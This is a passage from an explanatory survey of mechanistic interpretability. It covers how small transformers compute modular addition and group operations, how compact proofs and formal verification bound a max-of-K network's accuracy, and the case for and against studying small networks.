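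For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. The Alignment Research Center offers a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A contestant wrote on a forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but as of early December there seem to be no public final results for either phase. The Phase 1 scores above come from a public set of 50 networks, whereas the prizes depend on a new run on networks that no contestant has seen.

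## A small transformer that adds numbers on a clock face

ARC is stuck on a network with 432 parameters, yet one of the best-known successes of mechanistic interpretability involves a network with about 226,000. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fully reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because the count restarts at twelve. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

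The researchers used a looser standard than ARC's. They found a short algorithm, showed that it closely matches the network's weights and activations, and checked that the network still worked when they replaced some of its parts with the algorithm's formulas. They did not try to deduce the network's accuracy. Later researchers found that this account had left one layer unexplained and had probably misdescribed how such networks multiply.

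### Turning addition into rotation

The network reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. The algorithm uses several whole-number frequencies k. For each one, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding, which is the table of token vectors, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and each step from one number to the next moves the point by the angle w. The embedding does the same for b.
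2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these waves together to get the position of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights, so this step is only a weighted sum.
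4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies and picks the highest total. When c is the right answer, every cosine is cos(0) = 1.

A clock with five hours is small enough to follow by hand. With k = 1, each number is 72 degrees further round than the last. To add 2 and 4, step 1 gives the points (−0.81, 0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Step 2 combines them into (0.31, 0.95), which is the point at 72 degrees. Step 3 then scores the five answers:

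| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is correct because 2 + 4 = 6 and the count restarts at five.

Step 2 is the hard one because most of a transformer can add activations but can't multiply them. Attention can, because each head multiplies the values it copies by its attention weights. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention to *a* was close to 0.5 plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. In two of the heads, the copied values were waves of the same frequency, so their outputs contained the products that step 2 needs. The other two heads seemed only to strengthen the embeddings.

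### Why the network needs several frequencies

In exact arithmetic, one frequency is always enough to pick the right answer, but with 113 numbers on the circle the margin is tiny. The nearest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 below the right answer's score. Because the network exponentiates logits to get probabilities, it would have to multiply all its scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as likely as the nearest wrong one. Choosing a different k doesn't help, because 113 is prime and so every frequency puts the numbers at the same 113 points on the circle in a different order.

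Using several frequencies helps because each orders the numbers differently. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but only −0.65 at frequency 52. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59. That margin of 2.41 already makes the right answer about eleven times as likely as the highest-scoring wrong answer.

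### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had a substantial component at only six of them, and later layers made significant use of five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error of less than 0.55%.

The activations fitted less exactly. Along each of those ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits across all possible inputs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance.

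Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to see whether the parts outside their account mattered:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
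| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also hurt performance significantly, while removing any other frequency did not hurt it at all.

Removing everything the explanation leaves out mostly improves the network's performance. This suggests that what was removed is noise, but it also means that the simplified network isn't quite the one that training produced. ARC's standard would require accounting for the noise too.

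Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The fit was looser in some variants. In one network trained on 80% of the possible pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, although its answers were almost perfect.

### Tracking the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues studied the network mainly to explain grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. They trained theirs on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs) and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

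Knowing which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm and less on memory. The two measures divided training into three phases:

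- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs and made no use of the key frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The algorithm was forming out of sight.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorized answers and test loss suddenly dropped.

Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, appears to drive the change, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does. Networks trained without weight decay or another such constraint didn't grok. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a more efficient general one, also led to successful predictions of new effects, such as "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorizing.

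This is a benefit of understanding the mechanism, since test loss gave no sign of what was happening for 8,000 epochs. But researchers had to analyse the finished network before they could define the measures, and they couldn't use them to predict when grokking would happen. According to Barez and colleagues, grokking is still the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

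### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, including some with every attention weight fixed at the same value. Fixed attention can't multiply, so those networks needed another method.

One such transformer averages the two points on the clock face instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on. The midpoint's direction is either half the sum's angle or directly opposite it. The ReLU neurons can double that angle by combining absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

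The resulting score for answer c is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)). This is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so it depends on how far apart a and b are. On the five-hour clock, three pairs that all add up to 1 get different scores:

| Pair | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
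| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.31 |

Two points almost opposite each other have a midpoint near the centre, where all the lines meet, so pizza networks are less accurate on such pairs. The affected pairs differ between frequencies, which is another advantage of using several. A pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

To test the idea, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embeddings and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. For the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. They then trained many networks with a blend of fixed and normal attention. As the share of normal attention increased, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks changed at a higher share. At a width of 1,024, they eventually found a pizza-like network with entirely normal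 attention.

These two algorithms don't cover every case. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those for future work.

### The MLP as numerical integration

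In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that neither account explained how the MLP computes its output. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues had run it on every possible input to check that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP doubles the angle in pizza networks with a modulus of 59.

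Each neuron has its own phase φ, an angle that sets which sums it responds to most strongly. Apart from the pizza's distance factor, its activation is ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)). The weight from the neuron to answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with a phase exactly twice as large. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons the sum would be an integral over φ from −π to π:

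∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. In the main network, the neurons matched the integral to within 3% to 5%. The best error limit they could prove from the weights, without trying every input, was much weaker, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the difference to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and the integral was a close match for 82% of the frequencies those 100 networks used.

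Yip and colleagues' main network had fixed attention, so it should have been a pizza, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. The reason is that most of its neurons also contain a second, fainter wave at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which raises the score of the right answer where the pizza is weak and lowers it where the pizza is strong. The network still computes a pizza, but this correction makes its logits look like a clock's. At a weight of 0.4, for instance, the term would change the scores in the last table from 1, 0.81 and 0.31 to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.63.

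### What the earlier tests missed

Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same correction, which they called an "accompanying pizza". They judged it unimportant because their network was still 99.7% accurate without it. Their comparison of formulas couldn't show its effect on the logits because they kept only one circle, which removed the correction before they measured anything. Comparing the formulas with the whole network's logits would have shown the effect.

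Ablations and replacements can test whether the MLP produces what the original account predicts, which it did, but they can't fill the gap in that account by showing how the MLP does so. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes testing an explanation one step at a time, with this network as an example. But it treats attention and the MLP's input weights as a single step that produces cos(w(a+b)), so any mechanism with that output would seem to pass. Yip and colleagues set a harder test, in which an explanation must bound the MLP's error on all inputs using only its weights, without running the MLP on every input.

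Much of the first account reappears in later work, including the circular embeddings, the small set of frequencies and the final scoring step. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across seven earlier studies, but in one of them, by Zhong and colleagues, most networks failed the strict test for a circle.

The evidence for the multiplication in step 2 is weaker. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to the MLP neurons that share a frequency. In a true clock these inputs would lie on a circle, because attention would already have added the angles. In both networks they filled a disc, as a pizza's midpoints do. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur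 naturally in practice".

This is strong evidence about the first half of the computation, though their experiments used a modulus of 59 and not the original network. It is also compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues measured. They fitted product formulas to the neurons' activations after the ReLU, and a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves produces products by itself. So the clock still describes the network's scores well, but probably not how it computes them.

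### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks share one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the only number below 91 in both sets is 10.

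A prime such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so the networks use approximate cosets. At frequency 14, a number's neighbours on the circle are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, and at frequency 35 they are 42 above and below. Each neuron responds to the right answer and a run of its neighbours at that neuron's frequency, and only the right answer is in all the runs. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding is an exception, because it learns every frequency. The researchers don't know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

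McCracken and colleagues' algorithm is a template that different circuits can implement, and they compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. A template this general is easier for different networks to fit. But at a finer level, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found two distinct geometries. Networks that add the two embeddings produce a disc, while MLPs that receive them side by side produce a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

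Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition, in which two explanations are equivalent only if every network that fits one also fits the other. They approximate this by comparing the networks' internal representations. They tested networks built to follow six known programs for a different task, checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The four programs that sort the numbers had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count them. Whether two networks use the same algorithm can therefore be a matter of degree.

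### From addition to permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The ways of shuffling five cards form another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer c. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the comparison gives the clock's score, cos(w(a+b−c)), up to a constant factor.

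Chughtai and colleagues supported this with ablations and an analysis of the logits and weights. They reported mixed evidence for universality. All the networks used circuits from the same family, but which circuits a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied permutation networks trained under the same conditions but reached a different explanation, finding circuits built from cosets. For example, 24 of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards move the first card to the third place, and those 24 form a coset. A network can identify the combined shuffle by working out which cosets it belongs to, without multiplying any matrices.

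Two teams had examined much the same networks, and each had evidence for a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both. The weights contain a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. The group elements that send one chosen vector to a particular vector in the set form a coset, so each vector corresponds to a coset. The representation and the cosets therefore describe the same structure. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof about the networks' performance, which is a harder check than the earlier ones, which had not ruled out either explanation.

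### Why a network ends up with its particular frequencies

Research published in 2026 turned from what the networks compute to why training produces those computations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines networks with one layer of hidden neurons and no attention. After training, every neuron had a single frequency, with an output phase twice its input phase, as in Yip and colleagues' networks. Individual neurons give noisy signals, but their phases are spread so evenly that the noise cancels when the network adds the signals, and the total favors the right answer.

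He and colleagues also proved how a neuron gets its frequency. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and these compete during training. The one that starts strongest, with its input and output phases closest to their final relationship, grows exponentially faster than the rest. The main proofs are for neurons that square their input, but part of the analysis extends to ReLU.

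*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the idea to every finite group. It proves that, in an idealized form of training, each neuron converges on a single irreducible representation, one that can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, these representations are the frequencies. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that a two-layer network learns the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group's elements. At least in this setting, the order is less arbitrary than it looked in 2023.

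These results support a limited kind of universality, in which similar networks learn circuits from the same family and their random starting weights help determine which ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations as an open problem, because it varies between training runs and researchers discover it only afterwards. Even in the most thoroughly studied small task in the field, researchers have to inspect a new network to find out which frequencies it uses.

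## Proving a bound on accuracy from an explanation

Yip and colleagues proved a limit on their MLP's error using an idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). That paper set out to prove that a small transformer's accuracy is at least some number. Running the network on every possible input would prove this, but that proof is very long and takes no understanding. A good explanation of the network should allow a much shorter proof of nearly the same number. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and the accuracy that proof guarantees.

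Jason Gross, who led the project, had earlier helped verify the encryption code behind secure websites. He told Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the AXRP podcast, that he first wanted proofs about networks but came to see them mainly as a way to measure explanations, because proofs are so hard to get.

### What counts as a proof

Each proof consists of a computer program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a pen-and-paper argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. This length doesn't include time spent studying the network beforehand.

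Proving that the model's accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Testing inputs one by one raises this bound in proportion to the number tested, so proving 95% accuracy this way requires testing at least 95% of the inputs. An explanation is useful if it lets us prove the same bound with less work.

A proof is a harsher test of an explanation than ablation. An ablation test uses averages or random samples for the parts that the explanation leaves out, while a proof has to assume the values that would hurt performance most. Proofs also penalize an explanation that just traces the network's whole calculation on every input. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 talk, Gross points out that such an explanation scores perfectly on faithfulness but is useless for most purposes.

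### A transformer that picks the largest number

The network reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP, and its dimensions imply 8,320 parameters. The main experiments use K = 4, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the lists. The copies' average accuracy was 99.92%.

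Without an MLP, the network's calculation splits into five tables of numbers, which one can work out in advance by multiplying weight matrices together:

| Table | Size | What it determines | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores by token | 64 × 64 | How strongly the last number in the list attends to each number | Scores rise steadily with the number attended to, and hardly depend on the last number |
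| Attention scores by position | 64 × 4 | How position changes those scores | Negligible |
| Copying | 64 × 64 | What attending to a number adds to each answer's logit | Each number above about 6 favours itself |
| Output by position | 4 × 64 | What attending to a position adds to the logits | Negligible |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | What the last number adds to the logits without attention | Small |

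The network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. On the list 5, 10, 12, 11, this gives 12 about 73% of the attention, 11 about 21%, 10 about 6% and 5 almost none. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but only about one list in 7,000 has a largest number below 7.

### How each shortcut shortens the proof

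The first shortcut uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For example, if the network gets both 5, 5, 40, 30 and 20, 20, 40, 30 right, it must also get 5, 20, 40, 30 right, because a mixture can't do worse than the worse of the two. So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other). It still uses the three token tables exactly, but for the two position tables it assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

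With a second group of shortcuts, the proof no longer checks the third number separately. In the network the researchers examined most closely, copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 over any other. A smaller number could add about 43 to a wrong answer if it received as much attention as the largest. A number smaller by 1 receives about a third as much, so it could still add about 13 and overturn the lead, but a number smaller by 3 could add only about 1.1. The proof can therefore replace the rows of the copying table for all sufficiently small numbers with a single worst case. It counts a list as wrong if another number is too close to the largest, which is true of about 7% of lists.

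For the direct path, this proof also assumes the worst contribution that any last number could make, rather than using the contribution of the actual last number. A careless version of this combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one quantity is 10 when the largest number is high and 0 when it is low, while another is −10 when it is high and 0 when it is low. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by separating out an average, which they handle exactly, and taking the worst case only for deviations from it. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

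The third kind of shortcut simplifies the table of attention scores by token. If the last number makes no difference, every row of the table is the same, and 64 numbers can replace 4,096. More generally, a table is rank one if each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The attention table is nearly rank one, since its main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. A proof can use the main pattern and bound the error from leaving out the rest. The same approach works for the direct path.

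| Proof | Cases | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 16,777,216 | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | 1,048,576 | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers together | about 65,536 | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | about 65,536 | about 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplify attention and the direct path, with the cheapest error limits | about 65,536 | about 2 million | 28.3% |

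The cubic proof is the most impressive, since it needs about four million times less arithmetic than checking every list and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The last two proofs don't reduce the arithmetic further at this size, but they avoid steps that would take up most of the computation in a network with a larger vocabulary and wider layers.

The savings grow with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers (K = 20), checking every list would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Gross and colleagues tested 604 additional networks in this way, with lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

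### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies. One checks every list, one is the cubic proof, and the other 100 combine different ways of handling the attention scores, the direct path and the averages. For each strategy, they counted how many numbers must still be looked up after using the assumptions about the network's structure. Checking every list leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the shortest proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore did rely on more understanding, though 8,000 is about the number of parameters in the network.

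The copying table supports the same conclusion. Gross and colleagues understood that it copies, but not how its weight matrices combine to do so, and it was the one large table they couldn't simplify with little computation. Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that reasonably short proofs can't be found without understanding. The experiments are consistent with that claim, but they can't establish it because they cover only one kind of network on one task.

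Across all the strategies, fuller explanations went with worse guarantees, because the proofs were shorter and discarded more detail. Comparing proofs of the same kind is fairer. In those comparisons, networks whose attention scores were closer to rank one tended to get better guarantees, as expected if accurate explanations give tighter bounds. The clearest of these trends accounted for 41% of the variation.

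*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. One weakness is that the grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. With the same rank-one description of the attention scores, one way of bounding the remaining error guaranteed 67.5% accuracy and another only 28.4%. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

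### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like random noise. When they multiplied these remainders together, the noise changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. This is harmless because, on the same scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7.

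Multiplying the matrices out is the expensive step that a short proof is meant to avoid. Without it, the proof has to limit the product from facts about the separate matrices:

| How the error is limited | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Best method found that doesn't multiply out all four | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch any vector | about 43 |
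| Apply a limit on row differences matrix by matrix, in time proportional to the number of parameters | about 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | about 2,732 |

The last figure is larger than the whole range of attention scores, so it guarantees nothing. These limits are loose because they allow for each matrix amplifying exactly the errors passed on by the previous one. In practice, errors with no common pattern mostly cancel. The sum of 10,000 independent errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, typically has a magnitude of about 1, but in the worst case it is 100.

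Large networks multiply many more matrices, with non-linear steps in between, so worst-case limits could become too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability wouldn't solve the problem, because even a correct explanation of all the network's learned mechanisms would leave the noise to be checked by brute force.

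But the noise in this network had some structure. When the researchers replaced the leftover entries with random ones, the largest error averaged 1.31, well below the 1.85 with the actual entries. The actual errors were also larger for larger numbers. The researchers guess that training tolerates more noise for larger numbers because a large maximum tends to exceed the second-largest number by more.

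In 2025, Gross suggested two possible remedies. One is to train networks further so that noise with no function disappears. Further training can't remove interference from circuits that are useful for something else, so for that he suggested rearranging the network to do systematically what it now does only on average. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, but confirming this means comparing every pair. Choosing the directions by a rule could guarantee it without those comparisons. He told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

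### Worst-case proof or average-case estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the project but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must account for every interaction between parts of a network, including accidental ones. Proving that something has no hidden structure is often extremely hard. Nobody has proved, for instance, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nearly everyone expects it.

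ARC's alternative is to assume there is no structure until someone points it out, and estimate the average result on that basis. For the digits of π, the estimate is one tenth. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, applied the idea to the same max-of-K network. His estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and ARC reports that it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. The mechanistic estimates ARC later pursued in AlgZoo grew out of this approach.

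However, new evidence can overturn such an estimate. ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, but structure that the search missed, such as a deliberately planted backdoor, could make an estimate badly wrong. A proof can't fail in this way, and because it bounds each group of inputs separately, it also applies when some inputs become more common than they were in training, though the guarantee may be weaker. But if a proof guarantees only 95% accuracy, the network could do anything on the other 5% of inputs, including fail catastrophically in rare cases. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest moving from worst-case to typical-case guarantees as one way to handle the noise.

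### Extending the proofs to an MLP

Gross and colleagues left out MLPs, whose non-linear functions make proofs harder. Yip and colleagues tackled MLPs in their modular-addition network, where each neuron acts as a thin rectangle under a curve. Since the curve's slope never exceeds 2, the width of a rectangle limits its error. The whole calculation takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

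They repeated it on 100 similar networks. Where the MLP closely matched the integral, the median limit on the main part of the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive limit. The proof therefore captures something real about the mechanism. But it covers only the MLP's approximation of the integral, and does not directly show how often the whole network is right.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

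Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use proofs to certify that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs, and a small change to an input can break the match. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. An automated verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a small region around a chosen example.

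A second guarantee, for ablation, is that the output stays close to the original when the parts outside the circuit take any values they would take across a whole region of inputs. This removes the need to choose between zeros, averages and samples as replacement values.

The basic algorithm for finding a circuit starts with the whole network and removes parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still certify the result. The resulting circuit isn't always the smallest possible. Suppose three parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with exclusive-or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they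 give conditions under which that holds.

They tested the method on image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The parts were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, for the other three datasets. For the guarantee about changes to the input, the results were:

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that passed | Average parts, sampled and certified | Time per certified circuit |
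|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits pass by construction, and they are only slightly larger. The sampling method took less than a second per circuit, so certification takes thousands of times longer. Certifying the ablation guarantee on CIFAR-10 took even longer, about 90 minutes per circuit. Ordinary circuits met that guarantee between 33% and 63% of the time.

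These figures are a reason for caution about circuits that researchers have checked only on samples. The guarantee is narrower than the one in the max-of-K proofs, because it covers only small regions around particular images and shows which parts are sufficient there without explaining what they compute. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

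The max-of-K accuracy proofs cover networks with roughly 8,000 to 13,000 parameters. Yip and colleagues studied a network with about 200,000 parameters but bounded the error of only one step. None of these proofs concerns a language model trained on ordinary text. Gross and colleagues call scaling to larger models an open question, and say the answer depends largely on whether researchers can obtain accurate, detailed explanations of such models.

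## The case for starting small, tested on induction heads and arithmetic

The networks covered so far have between 10 and about 226,000 parameters, whereas current language models have billions. People who study small networks hope the work will eventually help with large ones, either because the same mechanisms recur or because the same methods work. Researchers have since looked in language models for two mechanisms first found in small transformers, which provides some evidence about whether that hope is justified.

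### Why start with networks that nobody uses

Researchers can check an explanation of a small network on every possible input. The modular-addition transformer has 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run all of them in moments. Nobody can do this for a language model, so a wrong explanation may go unnoticed because nobody tried the inputs that would expose it.

Mistakes are also easy to find in small models. Researchers can retrain a small network 150 times, as Yip and colleagues did, to check whether a mechanism was an accident of one training run. Other groups found the flaws in the clock explanation of modular addition in only about two years. The flaws would have been much harder to notice in a model where addition is one ability among thousands.

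The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a method that can't explain a network with a few hundred weights can't be expected to explain one with billions. ARC regards full understanding of the AlgZoo networks as practically a prerequisite for full understanding of a language model. It thinks the ambitious side of the field has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding very complex ones. ARC suspects that one cause is confusion over what counts as an explanation. Without an agreed definition, researchers can't easily tell a partial explanation from a complete one.

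A more optimistic reason is that small models may contain parts that recur in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied the simplest transformers possible to find patterns that could then apply to bigger models. A reader of Leo Gao's essay on ambitious interpretability proposed a strict version of this approach, in which researchers fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers, then four, and so on. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers practice with small models. Each puzzle provides the weights of a network trained on a task such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and solvers have to work out the network's algorithm.

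Whether researchers understand even a very small model depends on what one means by understanding. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to a set of very large tables. One table describes which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack", and the others describe how an earlier token changes those odds. They felt they understood such a model the way one understands a large database. They knew how it worked, but it contained far too much for anyone to hold in mind. They left out MLPs partly because they had made much less progress on them, so their account did not yet cover an ordinary one-layer language model.

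### Objections

Modular addition has an exact solution using sine and cosine waves, which training can find and a mathematician can recognize, but predicting ordinary text has no such solution. Researchers also tend to choose toy tasks for which they can imagine an answer, so their successes may show mainly that networks learn orderly solutions when the task is simple and well structured.

Some mechanisms also need a minimum size. A standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, so someone who insisted on fully explaining one-layer models first would have missed one of the best-known mechanisms in language models. In some ways, small networks may also be harder to understand than large ones. When a network has few neurons, each has to serve several purposes, whereas a large network may have enough neurons to dedicate a group to one job. This could be partly why ARC failed to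 explain 11 of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter network.
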